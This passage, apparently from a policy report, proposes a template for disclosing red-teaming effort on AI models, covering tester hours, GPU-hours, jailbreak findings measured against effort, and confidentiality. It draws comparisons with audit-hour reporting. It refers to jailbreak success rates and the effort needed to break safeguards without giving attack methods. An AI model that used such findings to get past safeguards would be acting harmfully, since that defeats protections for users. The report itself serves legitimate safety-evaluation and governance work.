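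Only one of these schemes, a template for open-weight models (which anyone can download and modify), has a field for the number of red-team participants. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) drew it up after examining 500 popular model cards for *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*. The field is marked "if disclosed", so a blank could mean that nobody tested the model or that the developer kept the number private. The template has no field for testers' hours, but it does have fields for whether the testers were employees or outside experts, the timeframe of the evaluation, any shortage of resources that limited it, and the effort needed to get past the model's safety training.

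| Scheme | Subject | Effort items |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Companies and their main models | Division of computing power, staff by team, cost of the model, names of outside evaluators |
| STREAM | Chemical and biological benchmarks | Test runs, graders and comparison groups, time to interpret results |
| AEF-1 | Working conditions of outside evaluators | Length of access |
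| Evaluation Cards | Published benchmark results | None among its four main measures |
| Open-weight safety card | Downloadable models | Red-team participants "if disclosed", timeframe, resource limits, effort to bypass safeguards |

### Audit hours in South Korea

Financial auditors in South Korea already publish their effort in detail. Since a change in the law in 2014, their audit reports have included a schedule of how many people in each role took part and how many hours they worked, with separate entries for the partner in charge, qualified accountants, trainees, specialists and the person who reviewed the quality of the audit. The schedule also separates reviews during the year from the year-end audit, and gives the dates of planning and fieldwork.

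Suppose two audits each take 2,000 hours, and trainees do 400 of those hours in one audit and 1,200 in the other. A breakdown by role shows that experienced people spent twice as long on the first audit, but a reader who saw only the totals would think the two were equally thorough. A total for red teaming has the same weakness when it combines specialists' hours with beginners' hours.

After a further reform in 2018, the accountants' professional body set standard hours for audits, which vary with factors such as the client's size and industry. Readers can compare a reported figure with the standard, although companies have complained that the standard raised their costs.

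Some of the most direct evidence that audit hours matter comes from *Audit effort and earnings management* (2008), in which Constantinos Caramanis and Clive Lennox studied 9,738 Greek audits from 1994 to 2002. When auditors worked fewer hours, companies were more likely to report suspiciously high earnings and more likely to adjust their results to just above zero. The true effect of extra hours may be larger than the study found, because auditors probably spend longer on accounts that look suspicious. But the study measured the hours auditors worked, and it doesn't show that publishing those hours improves audits. South Korea's experience can't easily settle that either, because the 2018 reform also had the government choose the auditors of many listed companies, which could have caused any later improvement.

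The comparison with AI fails in several ways. South Korea has thousands of audited companies, enough to work out a normal number of hours for a manufacturer of a given size. Only a handful of companies develop the most advanced AI models, and each new model may need different tests. Auditors also check similar records every year under common accounting standards, while red teams look for unknown weaknesses in a system that the developer may change during the test. Programs do much of the red teams' searching, so counting only human hours would leave out a large part of the work.

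Audit firms are separate from the companies they audit, and they keep timesheets because they plan and bill by the hour. A developer's own safety staff may keep no such records. The Korean schedule is therefore a better model for reporting the work of outside testers than for reporting a company's whole safety effort. Its breakdown by role and its dates would be easy to adopt.

### A sample template

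A template for AI could have one record for each major testing exercise and a short yearly record for the whole company. Separate records would stop readers from combining figures that belong to different tests, such as one test's headcount and another's hours.

| Field | What the developer reports | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The risk under test and what counts as a success | Public |
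| Who did the work | Employees, contractors, an outside firm or a government body | Public; individuals' names confidential |
| Number of testers | People, by level of experience | Public |
| Expert-hours | Total by level of experience, with preparation and report writing listed separately | Public; hours on each dangerous topic confidential |
| Dates | First and last day of testing, and the release date | Public |
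| Version | Model and safeguards under test, kind of access, and time spent on the final version | Public |
| GPU-hours | A100-equivalent total and the conversion rate | Public |
| Computing boundary | Whether the total includes the attackers, the model under attack, graders and failed runs | Public |
| Results against effort | Each distinct finding, with the hours or GPU-hours used before testers made it | Public after a delay; methods confidential |
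| Who checked the figures | The checker and the records it used | Public; records confidential |
| Company totals, once a year | Safety staff in FTE, spending, and safety's share of computing power, with the boundary for each | Staff and share public; spending confidential |

A standard report would state the purpose of the work first, because every other field depends on it. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends that evaluators specify why they developed a test and which risks it covers, so that readers can judge whether the method suits the aim. Hours spent looking for any harmful answer and hours spent looking for a universal jailbreak serve different purposes, so a report shouldn't add them together.

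Developers would also need to agree on what counts as a serious finding. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, has published version 1.0 of a framework for rating jailbreaks and is taking public comments until December 21, 2026. It plans to test whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings. If they do, the ratings could go in the results field, and readers could compare results from companies that now define a universal jailbreak differently.

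OpenAI's account of how biology PhDs tested GPT-5 already contains most of what one of these records would include. It mainly lacks the time spent on the final version, the point at which testers found each jailbreak, and an outside check.

### Plotting results against effort

An attack success rate alone can hide large differences in how hard a model is to attack. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two models that receive the same harmful request. One complies immediately, and the other refuses nine times before complying on the tenth attempt. If the test allows ten attempts, both models have an attack success rate of 100%.

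Their solution is a curve of success against computing. For each number of attempts *n*, they calculate two values:

risk = trials that succeeded within *n* attempts / all trials

average computing = computing used in all trials up to attempt *n* / number of trials

An attack stops using computing once it succeeds. Plotting risk against average computing for each *n* shows how quickly risk rises as an attacker uses more. A useful summary is the computing needed to reach 50% risk. The total includes computing used by the attacking program, the model under attack and the model that judges the answers, so it covers more than OpenAI's figure for Astra.

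A report needs risk curves for more than one attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared a small open-weight model with a same-sized version that had extra safety training. Against one automated attack, the training raised the computing needed to reach 50% risk from about 31 trillion operations to 45 trillion. Against another, the original model never reached 50% within ten attempts, but the safety-trained version did, at 189 trillion operations. A developer that published only the first curve would make the training look like a clear success.

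A large model could also look harder to attack only because it takes more compute to run, so the template would need to include the number of attempts as well as the GPU-hours. The experiments covered models with at most 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the method is more relevant to GPT-5.6 and Astra than the numerical results are.

The same kind of plot works for human testers. Suppose two teams each spend 380 hours attacking a model and find three serious flaws, and the developer fixes each flaw as soon as testers find it.

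| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Hours at which it found the flaws | 10, 25 and 60 | 120, 250 and 370 |
| Average | One per 127 hours | One per 127 hours |
| Hours on the final version | 320 | 10 |
| 95% upper bound for the final version | One flaw per 107 hours | One flaw per 3.3 hours |

Both teams found three flaws in 380 hours, but Team A attacked the final version for 320 hours without finding anything, while Team B had only ten hours with it. The bounds are rough because they come from the rule of three, but a reader couldn't calculate them from the totals alone.

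### Filling in the template for GPT-5.6 and Astra

The table applies the template to the outside red teaming and automated searches for jailbreaks described in OpenAI's cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. "Partial" means the card has some of the information but not enough to complete the field.

| Field | GPT-5.6 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Given | Given |
| Who did the work | Given: four private firms and the UK AI Security Institute | Given: four private firms |
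| Number of testers | Absent | Absent |
| Expert-hours | Absent | Absent |
| Dates | Partial: firms started on June 3 and worked for over a month | Absent |
| Version | Partial: safeguards changed during testing, but no time for the final version | Partial: no time for the final version |
| GPU-hours | Given: over 700,000 | Partial: about 200,000 for "one measured portion" |
| Computing boundary | Absent | Partial: only the model under attack, but the share of the search is unknown |
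| Results against effort | Partial: the UK institute often needed only hours | Absent |
| Who checked the figures | Absent | Absent |
| Company totals | Absent | Absent |

The GPT-5.6 card gives three fields in full, gives three in part and omits five. The Astra card gives two in full, gives three in part and omits six. Which fields are blank matters more than the small difference in the counts. Neither card gives a headcount or total hours for the private firms, although OpenAI published both for some of its GPT-5 testing in 2025. If OpenAI pays the firms for their time, it could probably fill in both fields from invoices.

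The two computing fields need to be read together. GPT-5.6 is rated "given" for GPU-hours and Astra only "partial", but Astra's figure is easier to interpret because OpenAI explained more about what it includes and excludes.

The marks measure disclosure, so a well-tested model can score badly. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 against the private firms, although it had fewer completed fields. Adding up the marks would also give every field equal weight, but the hours matter more than most other fields.

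### Padding

Plotting results against effort doesn't stop a developer from padding its hours, and can even encourage it. If testers find no problems in a thousand hours, that looks like strong evidence of safety, even if they had no chance of finding any.

The breakdown by experience would make crude padding visible. A stronger defence would be to have the same testers attack a control model with known flaws, as Kaur proposed, and use their success rates to weight their hours:

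weighted hours = specialists' hours + beginners' hours × (beginners' success rate / specialists' success rate)

Suppose specialists spend 100 hours on the real model and beginners spend 900, and nobody finds a flaw. On the control model, specialists find one flaw per 10 hours and beginners find one per 500. An hour from a beginner is then worth a fiftieth of an hour from a specialist, and the 900 hours add only 18:

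100 + 900 × (10/500) = 118

The raw total of 1,000 hours would support an upper bound of one flaw per 333 hours, but the weighted total supports a weaker bound of one per 39 hours of specialists' work. The developer would gain very little by paying for the extra 900 hours.

This works only if the flaws in the control model resemble those that testers might find in the real one. Beginners may do well against planted flaws that are easy to spot, which would make their hours look more valuable than they are. An outside evaluator should therefore choose the flaws and keep them secret from the testers. Developers could weight GPU-hours similarly, by running each attacking program against an older model whose weaknesses they already know.

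A developer could also leave out an entire exercise that went badly, and readers of the public records wouldn't notice. An auditor would therefore need a confidential list of every exercise and should confirm that the developer published a record for each one that reached an agreed minimum size.

Chae and colleagues warn of "safetywashing", in which a company looks responsible because it publishes many measures that do little to improve safety. A long list of effort figures could easily have this effect. Recording hours and findings together would at least make it harder to advertise the hours alone.

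### The burden on small developers

If a record takes 20 hours to complete, that equals 0.4% of the testing time for a developer that spends 5,000 hours on testing, and 10% for one that spends 200. One company declined to take part in the transparency index because its team was too busy to prepare a report, although the index has 100 indicators and is far more demanding than an 11-field template.

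Small developers could complete a short form listing the number of testers, their hours, the dates, the model version tested and the findings. Most of this would come from query logs and invoices. They could write "not recorded" where they had no figure, and skip the company totals, which would require staff to track their time. California, New York and Illinois already reserve their heaviest duties for large developers, and a voluntary template could do the same.

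Software could remove some of the work. Ghosh and colleagues point out that developers have been slow to adopt forms that someone must fill in by hand, partly because the forms repeat information from other documents. Their system extracts what it can from existing sources and accepts incomplete records. But it can't recover an unpublished number of testing hours, so someone at the developer or the testing firm would still have to supply it.

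Even a short form is worthwhile only if people use it. Chae and colleagues acknowledge research showing that compulsory disclosures, such as nutrition labels and privacy notices, can be costly without helping consumers. They reply that readers of model cards have more technical knowledge than ordinary consumers, which is also true of the insurers, auditors and researchers who would use effort figures.

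But user demand may not be enough to make developers fill in the template. Across the 500 popular cards that Chae and colleagues examined, the number of downloads was almost unrelated to how many safety and governance terms a card contained. Counting terms is a crude measure of documentation, but the result suggests that developers don't lose many users by leaving safety information out.

### Attackers and confidential fields

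Only a regulator or auditor should see the breakdown of testing hours by topic, because it could show attackers which areas were tested least. The public then couldn't tell if a developer had neglected testing on chemical weapons, for example, so the auditor should say publicly whether any major area had too little testing.

The time needed to break a safeguard is harder to classify. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that making attacks require more resources can be as effective as lowering their success rate, since attackers have limited resources and weigh their use against the likely gain. Publishing a figure of 300 expert-hours might therefore discourage people from trying, while publishing a figure of two hours would probably encourage them. Developers should fix the flaw before they publish the time, but they can't always do so before a launch.

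If developers published only the reassuring times, readers and attackers would learn to treat a missing time as a sign of weakness. A fixed delay would avoid this. For example, every developer could publish the results field 90 days after release, whatever the results. Regulators would see the figures immediately and could extend the delay for a serious flaw without a fix. They would have to extend some other delays too, so that an extension alone wouldn't tip off attackers.

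Most of the other public fields would give attackers little help. An attacker who learns that 19 people tested a model over ten days still doesn't know which methods worked. Testers' names should stay confidential unless the testers agree to publication, because criminals or foreign governments might try to recruit or threaten people who know a model's weaknesses well.

When a developer withholds a figure, an outside check can preserve some of its value. Reed and colleagues counted a STREAM item as met if a report left it out as sensitive but included confirmation from a third party. An effort report could include a similar entry, such as "withheld; an auditor compared the hours with invoices and found them accurate". Readers couldn't use the missing number in calculations, but they would know that it existed and that somebody outside the company had seen it.
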